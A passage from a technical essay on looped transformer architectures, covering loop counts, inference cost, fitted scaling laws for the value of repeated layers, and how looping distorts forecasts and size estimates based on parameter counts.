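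Under this limit, if Astra looped 32 times, as Huginn does, its repeated block could have at most six layers. Even the number of distinct layers would not be enough to determine Astra's parameter count, which also depends on how wide the layers are and how many experts they store.

According to Raschka, Nvidia's chief executive has said that Astra trained on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. An estimate from GPU hours would also require the length of the run.

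Some people also suspect that Anthropic's Claude Mythos loops its layers. That is speculation.

### Loop counts that vary by token

In Nanbeige4.2-3B, Inkling 2 Mini and GLM-5.4, the developer fixes the loop count, and every token gets the same number of passes. Huginn was trained with random loop counts, and whoever runs it can choose the number. In both cases, a single loop count, r, describes the computation.

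In Google's Mixture-of-Recursions design, a small learned part of the model called a router assigns each token one or more passes through the loop. Raschka explains that easy tokens leave early and harder ones stay longer. The Universal Transformer's halting mechanism had the same purpose.

The formula for training compute still works if r is the average number of passes per token. Suppose half the tokens take one pass, 30% take two and 20% take three. The average is 1.7, so an outsider who used the maximum of three would overstate the compute of the repeated block by about three quarters. The developer can measure the average during training. Once the model is in use, the average depends on what people ask it to do, so the model has no single figure for FLOP per token. The same model may use more compute per token on a proof than on small talk.

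GLM-5.4's gate also works token by token, but it saves no computation because both passes run for every token. The gate only controls how much of each result the model keeps. Z.ai reports that the first pass contributes more on harder tokens. According to Maier, the company's next step is to vary the loop count, with more passes for harder tokens. The Chinese portal 新浪网 (Sina) reports in *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) that Z.ai also intends to increase model size and loop depth. GLM-5.4's successors may therefore exceed its factor of 1.4.

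### Loops added to finished weights

Developers can add loops to a model long after its original training. McLeish and colleagues converted TinyLlama this way, and at 32 loops a token passes through 8 + 8 × 32 = 264 layers, 12 times as many as in the original model, even though the converted model stores fewer weights. Kellogg (2025), commenting on Bluesky about a conversion of this kind, noted that a little recurrence already improved accuracy a good deal, and asked whether the number of loops could vary, because most tokens don't need the extra compute.

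GLM-5.4 is also a conversion, done by the company that trained the base model. Other people can convert any open-weight model, possibly without changing its weights. On 4 December 2026, *Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (Titus, 2026) reported looping the middle 16 layers of Qwen4-35B up to three times. Despite the title, Alibaba did not build Qwen4 as a looped model. Titus froze all of the model's weights and trained only a 22.8-megabyte adapter that connects one pass to the next.

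With three passes, the model solved 585 of 681 test problems, against 561 for the unmodified version. Eleven of the 24 additional problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of 60 coding tasks, where the score rose from 29 to 40. Two passes gave no improvement on that set. On a harder set of 33 coding problems, three passes raised the score from 6 to 10, but a control run also scored 10. These are one developer's results on small test sets, so it is uncertain how much the loop helps.

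The change in computation is more certain. Layers 12 to 27 are the middle of a stack of about 40, so running them three times takes a token through about 72 layers, or about 80% more than before. The stored parameters hardly change, and training the adapter took very little compute compared with training Qwen4 itself. The published figures for Qwen4-35B's size and training compute therefore remain correct, but they don't reflect the extra computation per token. Users can change an open-weight model's loop count after release, so the developer's published count may not match the version in use.

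### What loops cost in use

Running a looped model in the straightforward way is slow because each loop needs the output of the one before. According to Yang and colleagues, the time for the repeated block is proportional to the loop count. If all layers take equally long, GLM-5.4 should take about 36% more time per token than its base model on the same hardware, and Nanbeige4.2-3B should take about twice as long as a single pass through its layers.

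Looping also increases memory use, because a standard implementation stores separate key-value cache entries for every loop. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, so it needs as large a cache as a conventional model with 44. Its developers tried sharing one cache between the two loops, which halved the cache but made the model worse, and they released the version with separate caches. The weights take no more room, which is much of the attraction of looping. Inkling 2 Mini comes as a 20-gigabyte file and runs on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

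GLM-5.4 avoids most of this. Its second pass reads the cache entries from the first pass and keeps its own entries only for the last 128 tokens. At the model's maximum length of a million tokens, a full second set of entries for the 28 repeated layers would make the whole cache about a third larger, while entries for 128 tokens add almost nothing. The base model also uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selected subset of earlier tokens. The second pass reuses the selection from the first, which Z.ai says works nearly as well as selecting again. Reusing it saves some compute, so 36% is probably a slight overestimate of the compute the loop adds.

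The compute needed for an answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes. Developers argue that looped models need fewer, because more of the reasoning happens inside each token. In Z.ai's 30-billion-parameter experiment, the looped version wrote between 2% and about 15% fewer. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) also claims that looping lets the model "reach the right answer with fewer tokens". Artificial Analysis measured about 152,000 output tokens per task for Inkling 2 Mini, 38% more than Qwen3.8 27B needed for the same score. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that looping lengthens answers, but looping doesn't guarantee shorter ones. Inkling 2 Mini still cost much less per task, $0.59 against $3.53, because each token costs so little, and it took 9 minutes against 38.

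GLM-5.4 tends to reflect and correct itself at length, which Z.ai calls "marathon thinking". Maier cites early coding tests in which it took about four times as long as a competing model at its highest effort setting.

The parallel loop transformer, the design that Yang and colleagues use, can nearly eliminate the delay from looping, with some loss of quality. Each loop after the first starts from the previous loop's result for the preceding token, plus the current token's embedding. Those earlier results are already available, so the chip can compute all the loops for a new token at the same time. The later loops share the first loop's cache and add a window of 64 tokens, so memory use also stays almost constant. Quality suffers because the later loops work from the preceding token's state instead of the current token's. Yang and colleagues found that this mismatch is about the same size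 at every loop while the benefit of each new loop shrinks, and they use this to explain why two loops worked best.

The parallel design reduces waiting time and memory, but not the number of operations. A model that loops four times this way still needs about four times the FLOP in its repeated block, although it can produce tokens nearly as fast as a model that doesn't loop. So you can't reliably tell how many times a closed model loops by timing its output.

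## What an extra loop is worth in parameters

Besides its unique and compute-equivalent parameter counts, a looped model has a loss-equivalent count, which is the size of a non-looped model that reaches the same loss on the same number of training tokens. In a standard dense transformer all three are equal. For one looped model with r = 4, Schwethelm and colleagues report 410 million unique, 1 billion compute-equivalent and about 580 million loss-equivalent parameters.

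Suppose a non-looped model has 20 layers and a billion weights, or 50 million per layer. The looped version of the same width stores eight layers, or 400 million weights, plus almost 10 million for the injection matrix. Four of the eight layers run four times, so each token still passes through 20 layers and takes about as much compute as in the billion-parameter model.

The third size has to be found by experiment, because we can't calculate how much a repeated layer helps a model predict text. Schwethelm and colleagues found that running a block four times helps about as much as having 1.9 different blocks. The four repeated layers therefore count as 7.6 layers. Adding the four layers in the prelude and coda gives 11.6, so the model reaches the same loss as a model with 11.6 different layers, or 580 million weights.

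### Fitting one law to 116 runs

The estimate comes from 116 training runs, 29 for each of r = 1, 2, 4 and 8. All the models have an effective depth of 20, so for a given width and budget they can train on nearly the same number of tokens. The budgets ranged from 4.6×10¹⁷ to 2.15×10¹⁹ FLOP, with several widths at each budget, and every model trained on the same stream of educational web text.

Schwethelm and colleagues then fitted a single formula to all the runs:

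L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

This is Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law with N replaced by the loss-equivalent parameters, shown in brackets. The recurrence-equivalence exponent, φ, measures how much capacity the repeated weights add. If φ is 1, running a block r times is as good as having r different blocks, and if φ is 0, the extra loops add nothing.

The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53 from refitting the law to 200 random resamples of the data. None of the resamples gave a φ of 0 or 1. Separate fits to the smaller and larger budgets gave 0.44 and 0.49. The researchers repeated the experiment with effective depths of 18 and 24, and all 240 runs together gave 0.47.

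The table applies φ = 0.46 to models of the same width as a billion-parameter, 20-layer transformer. It leaves out the small injection matrix.

| Loop count r | Unique parameters | Compute-equivalent | Loss-equivalent | Compute per loss-equivalent parameter, relative to no looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | 1.0 |
| 2 | 600 million | 1,000 million | 750 million | 1.3 |
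| 4 | 400 million | 1,000 million | 580 million | 1.7 |
| 8 | 300 million | 1,000 million | 460 million | 2.2 |

The last column shows why a looped model does worse than a plain one at equal training compute when φ is below 1. For a given number of tokens, loss depends on the loss-equivalent size, while training compute depends on the compute-equivalent size. A looped model and a plain one with the same loss-equivalent size and the same number of tokens therefore reach the same loss, but the looped one uses more compute, about 1.7 times as much at r = 4. Making the model wider or training it for longer doesn't remove this disadvantage, because the ratio is the same at every size.

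When each architecture used its best width for the budget, the measured loss of looped models was higher than that of non-looped ones by 0.03 to 0.06 nats at r = 2, 0.05 to 0.08 at r = 4 and 0.09 to 0.12 at r = 8. Nats are units based on the natural logarithm, and a loss 0.06 nats lower means the model typically gives the correct next token about 6% more probability.

A larger check used about 4×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 20 times the top of the original range. It trained a non-looped model with 1,136 million parameters and an r = 4 model with 464 million, each on 47 billion tokens. The looped model's final loss was 0.061 nats higher, a gap within the range for r = 4 at the smaller budgets.

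### Changing the value of a loop

The value 0.46 comes from one architecture and one training method. Schwethelm and colleagues changed each of them and refitted the law on their four smaller budgets. The unmodified design gives 0.45 on those budgets.

Truncating backpropagation to the last half of the loops lowered φ to 0.38. The early loops still run, but the weights get no direct gradient from them. The loss still improved because the researchers used the saved compute to train on more tokens. Because each loop was worth less, the best model for a given compute budget was wider and took more compute to run.

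Hyperconnections raised φ to 0.65. Instead of carrying one working state from loop to loop, as the usual design does, they carry two in parallel and mix them with a few learned numbers at each loop, 32 in all for r = 4. At φ = 0.65, four runs of a block are worth about 2.5 blocks instead of 1.9, and the r = 2 models matched or beat the non-looped ones at some budgets. But the non-looped models did not get an equivalent upgrade, so part of the increase may come from a general improvement in how information moves through the layers. Schwethelm and colleagues expect that upgrading them would change φ only modestly.

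### Why the gain levels off

A power law such as r^0.46 grows without limit, so it predicts that even a small block could match any model if it looped enough times. That is implausible, since a fixed set of weights can hold only a limited amount of information. Schwethelm and colleagues treat their formula as an approximation for low loop counts, and two later studies replaced it with a curve that has an upper limit.

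Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, trained nearly 600 models with up to 16 loops. With full backpropagation, their law makes r runs of a block worth

exp[1.11 × (1 − r^(−1.26))]

different blocks, which can never exceed about 3.

| Loop count r | Worth in blocks, power law (φ = 0.46) | Worth in blocks, law with a ceiling | Cost in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2 |
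| 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 16 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 16 |
| 32 (extrapolated) | 4.9 | 3.0 | 32 |

In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) fitted several laws to models with at most eight loops and used them to predict the loss at 16 loops. The typical error was 0.009 nats for a law with a ceiling, 0.031 for a power law, and 0.26 for a law that counts every loop as a full new block.

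The two columns of the table also differ at the low end, where a second loop is worth 0.4 of a block in one and 0.9 in the other. Xiong and colleagues used the same architecture and training recipe as Schwethelm and colleagues, so the shape of the models may be the reason. Schwethelm's non-looped models all have 20 layers, while Xiong's have between 8 and 16, depending on their size. A second loop probably helps more when the model had too few layers to begin with.

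Under the law with a ceiling, a model that loops twice, with about half its weights in the repeated block, needs 3% more compute than a non-looped model to reach the same loss. Four loops require 43% more compute and eight require 138% more. In the direct test, at about 2×10¹⁹ FLOP and two smaller budgets, two-loop models had 27% to 32% fewer parameters than the best non-looped models and came within 0.008 nats of their loss. When the largest two-loop model trained on 8% more tokens, its loss was 0.007 nats lower than the non-looped model's.

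The choice of law matters at high loop counts. For Huginn, which averages 32 loops, Xiong's full law gives 5.8 billion loss-equivalent parameters after allowing for truncation, while the power law with φ = 0.38 gives 7.1 billion. Both estimates are extrapolations to twice as many loops as anyone used in fitting these laws, but they are far below Huginn's roughly 26 billion compute-equivalent parameters and close to the size of OLMo-7B, the conventional model that Huginn roughly matched on standard benchmarks.

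### When the number of weights is fixed

The case for looping usually starts from a memory limit. A developer building a model for a phone, for example, may want the best model that fits in a fixed amount of memory, regardless of compute. The right comparison is then with a non-looped model of the same stored size.

Looping does clearly better on that comparison. Prairie and colleagues designed Parcae, a looped model that avoids a common training failure in which the working state grows from one loop to the next until training breaks down. They trained it at four sizes, looping the middle third of the layers eight times, and compared it with non-looped models that had the same number of parameters and the same training tokens. Parcae did better at every size. With 770 million parameters, it scored 25.1 on CORE, an average over 22 language tasks, compared with 22.4 for the non-looped model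 of that size and 25.5 for a non-looped model with 1.3 billion parameters.

On CORE, Parcae's looped model with 770 million parameters matches a non-looped model with 1.3 billion. In validation loss, it closed only about half the gap between the two non-looped models, which gives it a loss-equivalent size of roughly 1 billion parameters if both sizes trained on the same number of tokens. By that estimate, its eight loops are worth about 1.9 blocks, a φ of roughly 0.3. Its compute-equivalent size is 1.9 billion parameters in training, where gradients pass through half the loops, and 2.6 billion in use. It therefore uses about 45% more compute per token than the 1.3-billion-parameter model in training, and twice as much in use.

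Ouro's developers claim two to three times the parameter efficiency of a standard transformer. If that held for loss at equal training tokens, φ would be between 0.5 and 0.8, which is above the baseline value in Schwethelm's experiments but below 1. However, Ouro's four passes use about four times as much compute per token as a single pass. *SMELT* (2026), a study of looped mixture-of-experts models, classes Ouro's gains as reasoning improvements that don't control for the extra FLOPs.

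When a model's size is fixed, looping can improve it more than spending the same compute on extra training tokens, which help less and less once a small model has seen a great many. Prairie and colleagues compared looped and non-looped models of 140 million parameters at equal training compute. At 10¹⁸ FLOP the non-looped model scored slightly higher on CORE, 7.9 against 7.6. At 6.4×10¹⁹ FLOP the looped model, now with ten loops, scored 16.2 against 15.0. At that budget the non-looped model was training on more than 500 tokens per parameter, compared with the rule of thumb of 20.

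Developers who deliberately overtrain small models are in a similar position. *Truncate or Not?* finds that the best loop count for a model of fixed size rises slowly with the compute budget, from one to two to four. Under Xiong and colleagues' law, ten times the compute calls for about 1.7 times as many loops and 5.8 times as many tokens. Prairie's estimates are 2.5 and 6. In *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), two-loop models trained on 80 tokens per parameter reached a given loss with fewer FLOP than non-looped models trained on 160.

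A loop can be worth more than a new block when fresh text is scarce and training repeats the same data. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. Larger models began to memorise the text, and the usual remedy, a stronger penalty on large weights, only partly helped. Models with added loops matched the larger models' best result with 2.2 times less compute, and the best loop count rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. Adding the same depth with new weights did not bring this gain.

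### The 7.4-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-3 13B

In the same paper, a model with 7.4 billion parameters scored 0.387 on CORE, against 0.385 for the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The smaller model used 1.23×10²¹ FLOP, while GPT-3 13B used 2.31×10²², about 19 times as much.

The model started training with 5 billion parameters and grew partway through by copying its middle layers. The copies then trained separately, so all 7.4 billion weights in the finished model are distinct and each is used once per token. Its compute therefore matches its parameter count as in a standard transformer, and the result is not about looping. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues call the comparison indicative, because the two models trained on different data and the GPT-3 score is an estimate. Compared with their own standard transformer trained on the same data, the saving at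 that budget was a factor of 1.8.

They tested looped versions of the design at up to about 10²⁰ FLOP. At that budget, a looped model that goes from two loops to four partway through training needed 1.36 times less compute than a standard transformer. Most of the gain comes from normalising the working state between stages and adding the prelude's output back in, which all their variants do, rather than from repeating weights. A non-looped model with that one change was already 1.25 times more efficient than a standard one, and a model with a constant two loops did about as well. Growing the loop count therefore adds a factor of about 1.1.

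The experiments also directly measure how much extra compute weight sharing requires. A two-loop model needed 6% to 8% more than a model with the same layout but two separate copies of the block, and models that grew to four passes needed 14% to 16% more. These increases are smaller than those in Schwethelm's experiments, and they did not grow with the budget.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues at New York University and Q Labs attribute the gains to computational depth, the number of layers that meaningfully influence the prediction. They estimated this by turning the state after each layer into a prediction and finding the point after which it stayed close to the final one. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a standard deep transformer used about 20 layers by this measure. A model with the same number of layers and the extra normalisation used 24, and one that also grew during training used 36. Looped and non-looped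 versions of the same design scored the same, so repeated weights provide as much usable depth as new ones. The measure is rough because it can miss idle layers in the middle of the stack.

### Mixture-of-experts models

For dense models, nobody has shown that weight sharing itself beats new weights on fresh data at equal compute. Mixture-of-experts models can do better, because the designer can replace the weights that looping removes by adding experts, which increase the number of stored weights but add almost no FLOPs.

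*SMELT* compares looped and non-looped models with up to 54 billion parameters. In one example, a 12-layer model runs its middle six layers twice. Its designers reduced the width from 1,280 to 1,056 to offset the compute of the six extra layer runs, and raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost weights. The looped and non-looped models then had almost the same FLOP per token, total parameters and cache size. The looped model reached a lower loss in every comparison. It needed 7% to 10% less compute for the same loss at 10²⁰ FLOP and 15% to 18% less at 10²¹, depending on the model's sparsity. In this design the loss-equivalent size is larger than the compute-equivalent size. Running the middle layers three or four times was worse than running them twice, because the model had to be narrower to keep FLOP per token the same.

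The reason looping helps these models is less certain. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi suggest that a token can visit different experts on each pass, so a repeated layer still uses new weights, and they found that more experts raise the maximum gain from looping. But in the SMELT measurements, the two passes used largely the same experts. Attention changed more, shifting on the second pass from the opening tokens towards tokens relevant to the content. Both effects may contribute.

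The table sets out what each comparison holds equal, which accounts for most of the apparent disagreement between them.

| Study | Held equal | Left to differ | Result for the looped model | Largest run compared with a non-looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Compute, layers run per token | Unique parameters | Loss 0.03 to 0.12 nats higher | 4×10²⁰ FLOP |
| Xiong and colleagues, two loops | Compute | Unique parameters, tokens | Within 0.008 nats with about 30% fewer parameters | 2×10¹⁹ |
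| Prairie and colleagues, four sizes | Unique parameters, tokens | Compute | 770 million matches 1.3 billion on CORE | about 2×10²¹ |
| Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, growing loop count | Loss | Compute | 1.36 times less compute than a standard transformer | 10²⁰ |
| *SMELT* | FLOP per token, total parameters, cache | Width, number of experts | 7% to 18% less compute for the same loss | 2×10²¹ |
| Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, long run | Training compute | Parameters, cost in use | Matches a model about twice its size on reasoning tests | about 4×10²¹ |

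The figures for Prairie and for Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi are estimates from the model sizes and token counts, the latter assuming a trillion training tokens.

A figure such as "twice the parameter efficiency" can therefore be correct and still give no information about compute. It also can't be applied to another row. Multiplying Ouro's 1.4 billion parameters by three to estimate its capability uses a ratio from benchmark scores. Putting the tripled count into 6ND would give about three quarters of Ouro's training compute, even though the ratio doesn't measure compute.

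### Running more loops after training

Some looped models let the user choose the loop count, but extra loops help only up to a point. Huginn's scores on mathematics word problems rise steeply with more loops and flatten at around 32, the average number used in training.

Prairie and colleagues measured this flattening in detail. They trained models with an average of 2 to 12 loops and ran them with up to 24. The loss follows

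L(T) = L∞ + Z·e^(−zT)

where T is the number of loops in use, L∞ is the lowest loss the model can reach, and Z and z are fitted constants. Each extra loop removes a constant fraction of the remaining gap. In practice the improvement stops near the average loop count from training, and models that trained with more loops approach their floor more slowly.

The 140-million-parameter model, trained with an average of eight loops, got nearly all of its gain from the first three extra loops. Its loss was 3.28 and its CORE score 7.5 with one loop, 2.97 and 13.5 with four, and 2.95 and 14.0 with eight. The non-looped model of the same size had a loss of 3.07 and a CORE score of 13.0, both better than the looped model's results with one loop.

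Schwethelm and colleagues say that Ouro's developers also report no gains beyond the loop count used in training, and conclude that designers should treat the loop count as a fixed part of the architecture. But on small puzzles with a repeated procedure, models can sometimes solve longer versions by looping more often than they did in training. Nobody has shown this reliably for general text.

Models trained with few loops can also do better than models trained with more. LoopCoder-v2 did best with two loops, which may be partly because its parallel design adds a penalty to every later loop. But without that design, two loops also did better than three or four in the SMELT experiments, and Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found that the best number on fresh data was between one and two.

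### Knowledge and reasoning

The argument that looping helps more with reasoning than with recalling facts is stronger than the evidence for it. When Saunshi and colleagues compared looped and conventional models at equal FLOPs, the looped models did about as well on reasoning tasks and much worse on memorisation.

Schwethelm and colleagues tested their models on 18 tasks in four groups, measuring the loss on the correct answer. On factual questions with no reference text, the non-looped model did best at every compute budget, and the gap generally grew with the loop count. On questions about a passage in the prompt, models with two or four loops kept up with the non-looped model, and only the eight-loop model was consistently worse. Refitting the law to each group gave φ = 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension, compared with 0.46 for ordinary text. Even factual recall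 therefore suffered less from weight sharing than general prediction did.

They could not fit φ for the two groups closest to reasoning, mathematical word problems and puzzles that involve looking up variables, because the differences between loop counts were no bigger than the differences between repeated runs of the same model. The larger check run was also inconclusive, as the looped and non-looped models did about equally well on the puzzles. The models were probably too small to show an effect, if there is one.

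The SMELT study compared looped and non-looped models that store the same number of weights, and the largest looped model led in all six groups of benchmarks, including world knowledge. This fits the view that when looped models do worse at recall, the cause is that they store fewer weights, not that they repeat layers. Looping helped more on code than on other types of text, and its advantage grew with the number of worked examples in the prompt. Similarly, the twofold saving in total parameters that Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi found appeared on reasoning benchmarks.

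### How far the tests are from frontier scale

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues take 10²⁵ FLOP as the budget of a modern pretraining run, and the biggest runs probably use more. The 116 runs behind φ = 0.46 used at most 2.15×10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 500,000 times less than that budget. The larger check run used 25,000 times less than the budget, and the biggest comparison between looped and non-looped models in the table used about 2,500 times less.

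Looped models have been trained with more compute, but with no non-looped model of equal compute for comparison. Huginn took about 1.2×10²³ FLOP. The larger Ouro model has 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5×10²³ FLOP if it looped four times throughout. Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.4 matches far larger models also lacks such a comparison.

The trends within the tested range are mixed. Schwethelm's φ was slightly higher at the larger budgets, and the gap between Xiong's two-loop and non-looped models shrank as compute grew, but Xiong's fitted law still ranks non-looped dense models first at every budget. The SMELT saving grew by about eight percentage points with a tenfold increase in compute, and extrapolating the fitted curves another tenfold, to 10²² FLOP, gives a saving of 20% to 24%. The uncertainty grows faster than the estimate, and at two of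 the three sparsity levels the 95% interval at 10²² FLOP runs from no saving to about half the compute.

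## Forecasts that use model size

Forecasters use parameter counts to extend trends in model size, convert compute budgets into model sizes, guess the size of models whose developers keep it secret, and measure how fast training methods improve. Each method assumes that a model uses every weight once per token. Looped models violate this assumption, which makes some of the results too high and others too low. Forecasts that start from measured compute hardly change.

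### Trend lines

The simplest forecast plots the parameter counts of leading models against their release dates and extends the line. It assumes that size will keep growing as it has, and that size tracks what the forecaster cares about, usually training compute or capability. Looping increases compute without increasing size. Suppose a developer trains a conventional model with 123 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP. The next model has the same number of weights and trains on the same text, but runs 80% of the weights four times. It takes 3.4 times as much compute, yet a chart of model sizes shows no change. A forecaster who uses that chart to estimate compute or capability will underestimate both.

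Charts of depth have a similar problem. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show that leading models have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years earlier, although parameter counts and datasets have grown by orders of magnitude. GLM-5.4 could appear on such a chart with 78 layers or with 106, depending on whether the chart counts a looped layer once or each time it runs. A chart that counts only stored layers won't show the depth that developers add with loops.

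A database can also overstate a model's parameter count. When a developer doesn't publish the count, Epoch AI adds up the weights of the layers in the architecture description. For a looped model, that works only if the description distinguishes the layers stored from the layers run. In a short post about Astra, Raschka wrote, using Nanbeige4.2-3B as an example, that looping "roughly doubles the size of the model", which is true of its compute per token but not of its stored weights. Someone who entered the model as 44 layers would record nearly twice its real parameter count.

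### From a compute budget to a model size

Forecasters can often project a future budget, from spending on chips, more easily than a future model. They turn the budget into a size with three premises:

1. A future training run will use C FLOP.
2. Training compute is 6ND.
3. A scaling law gives the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

With the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, these premises give N = √(C/120). A budget of 5×10²⁵ FLOP would then pay for a model with 645 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. Many developers use more text per parameter than that, so take 20 trillion tokens instead:

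N = 5×10²⁵ / (6 × 2×10¹³) ≈ 417 billion

This is right for a conventional dense model. If the developer loops, the premise that training compute is 6ND fails, and 417 billion is only the compute-equivalent size. With a looped share of 0.8 and four loops, the correction factor is 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, so the model stores 417/3.4 ≈ 123 billion parameters. For the loss-equivalent size, count the 20% of weights that run once at face value and multiply the rest by 4^0.46 ≈ 1.89:

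123 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.89) ≈ 210 billion

| | Conventional model | Looped model (f = 0.8, r = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5×10²⁵ FLOP | 5×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Compute-equivalent parameters | 417 billion | 417 billion |
| Unique parameters | 417 billion | 123 billion |
| Loss-equivalent parameters | 417 billion | about 210 billion |

A forecast of the model's memory needs would be 3.4 times too high, so it would underestimate how many people could run the model on their own hardware. A forecast of its loss would be too low, because a conventional model with 210 billion parameters would reach the same loss on the same text with 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, half the budget.

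The ratio in the third premise also changes. Schwethelm and colleagues found that, at a given budget, looped models reached their lowest loss at greater widths and with fewer training tokens than non-looped ones. Someone who applies the usual ratio will therefore also overestimate how much text the run uses. The error is larger for an outsider who calculates the amount of text from the published size and the compute. In the example, 5×10²⁵ FLOP and 123 billion parameters imply 68 trillion tokens, 3.4 times the true number.

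### How uncertain the 210 billion is

The 95% interval for φ, 0.41 to 0.53, gives a range of 198 to 229 billion. This range reflects only the scatter among Schwethelm's own runs, and the example is well outside them. Its budget is about two million times the largest in the fit, and its looped share is 0.8, compared with 0.35 to 0.67 in the main set of runs. Schwethelm and colleagues call their formula a "pre-saturation local approximation" and warn that values of φ measured against different baselines aren't comparable.

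Other fitted laws give quite different answers for the same model:

| Assumption | Four loops are worth | Loss-equivalent size |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi's law, dense model | 1.3 blocks | 154 billion |
| The same law, mixture-of-experts model with a tenth of its weights active | 1.5 blocks | 171 billion |
| Schwethelm's baseline, φ = 0.46 | 1.9 blocks | 210 billion |
| Schwethelm's models with hyperconnections, φ = 0.65 | 2.5 blocks | 266 billion |
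| Xiong and colleagues' law with a ceiling | 2.5 blocks | 270 billion |

For the mixture-of-experts row, the 123 billion stored parameters of the example become 123 billion active ones.

The estimates fall as the baseline models get deeper. Xiong's had 8 to 16 layers, and those of Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi had 20 to 32. The three studies differ in other ways too, so this may be a coincidence. But if a loop helps less when a model already has many layers, then a frontier model with 100 layers would gain little, and the true figure would be near the bottom of the range or below it. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi also trained the largest models in the three studies, with up to a billion active parameters and 500 billion training tokens, but used thousands of times less compute than the example.

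### Guessing the size of a closed model

An outsider who has estimated a closed model's training compute from GPU hours can divide by 6D, where D is the number of training tokens, to get its parameter count. For a looped model, this gives the compute-equivalent size, which is larger than its actual parameter count.

Estimating a model's size from its price assumes that a company's price per token follows its costs, that its costs follow the FLOP per token, and that the FLOP per token are twice the number of active parameters. Only the last assumption depends on the architecture, and it is false for looped models. The 123-billion-parameter model in the example uses about as much compute per token as a conventional model with 417 billion parameters, so an estimate from its price would be about 417 billion. Prices are a rough guide anyway. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported in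 September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, so the models used for comparison have to be very recent.

The price of a whole answer is even harder to interpret. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described looping as a way to use less computing power per prompt. Each loop adds operations to every token, so looping can save computing power only if the model writes fewer tokens or is smaller than the conventional model it replaces.

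An outsider who infers a model's size from its speed would overestimate the parameter count of an ordinary looped model, which takes about as long per token as a conventional model of the same effective depth. If the loops run in parallel, the speed would suggest roughly the right parameter count, but the outsider would miss most of the compute.

Factual knowledge is a better indicator of how many weights a model stores. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, chosen so that a model can't reason its way to the answers. Li tested 201 models from 27 vendors and found that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The method assumes that storing facts takes up weights, so that a model's score indicates how many it has. The 90% interval is about a factor of three in either direction, wider than for estimates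 from the cost of running a model. For models with heavy safety training, the result is only a lower bound, because they refuse some questions they could answer.

Looping should affect this method the least. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in Li's scores and active parameters only 41%, so the scores depend more on what a model stores than on what it uses per token. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi's largest comparison fits this pattern. They trained two mixture-of-experts models with the same training compute, a looped one with 1.3 billion total parameters and a conventional one with 2.9 billion. With four loops, the looped model nearly matched the conventional one on mathematics word problems (41.5% against 42.9%) but scored much lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall (27.1% against 39.8%).

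Schwethelm's φ for factual questions was 0.58. At that value, the looped model in the example would recall facts like a conventional model with about 240 billion parameters. A size estimate from a knowledge test could therefore fall anywhere from 123 to 240 billion. The top of that range is about twice the stored size, which is still within Li's margin of error.

An outsider could in principle detect looping from the gap between the price estimate of 417 billion parameters and the knowledge estimate of about 123 billion, but that gap is about as large as the error of the knowledge test alone. Sparse models also produce a gap in the opposite direction. Suppose the looped model has 123 billion active parameters and 1.2 trillion in total. Its price would suggest 417 billion active parameters and its knowledge 1.2 trillion in total, so an outsider would take it for an ordinary mixture-of-experts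 model that uses a third of its weights per token, when it actually uses a tenth.

### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Forecasts of AI capability usually combine growth in training compute with improvements in what each FLOP achieves. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured those improvements. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

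N_eff = N·e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ a reference year, and α′ and β′ are fitted rates. If a 2023 model reaches the loss that a 2020 model would have needed twice the parameters for, its effective size is double its actual size. The argument then runs:

1. A model's loss depends on its effective parameters and effective data.
2. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.
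3. Growth in effective compute beyond the growth in actual compute is algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues estimated from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Their method used each model's loss, date, parameter count and dataset size, and didn't require measurements of compute.

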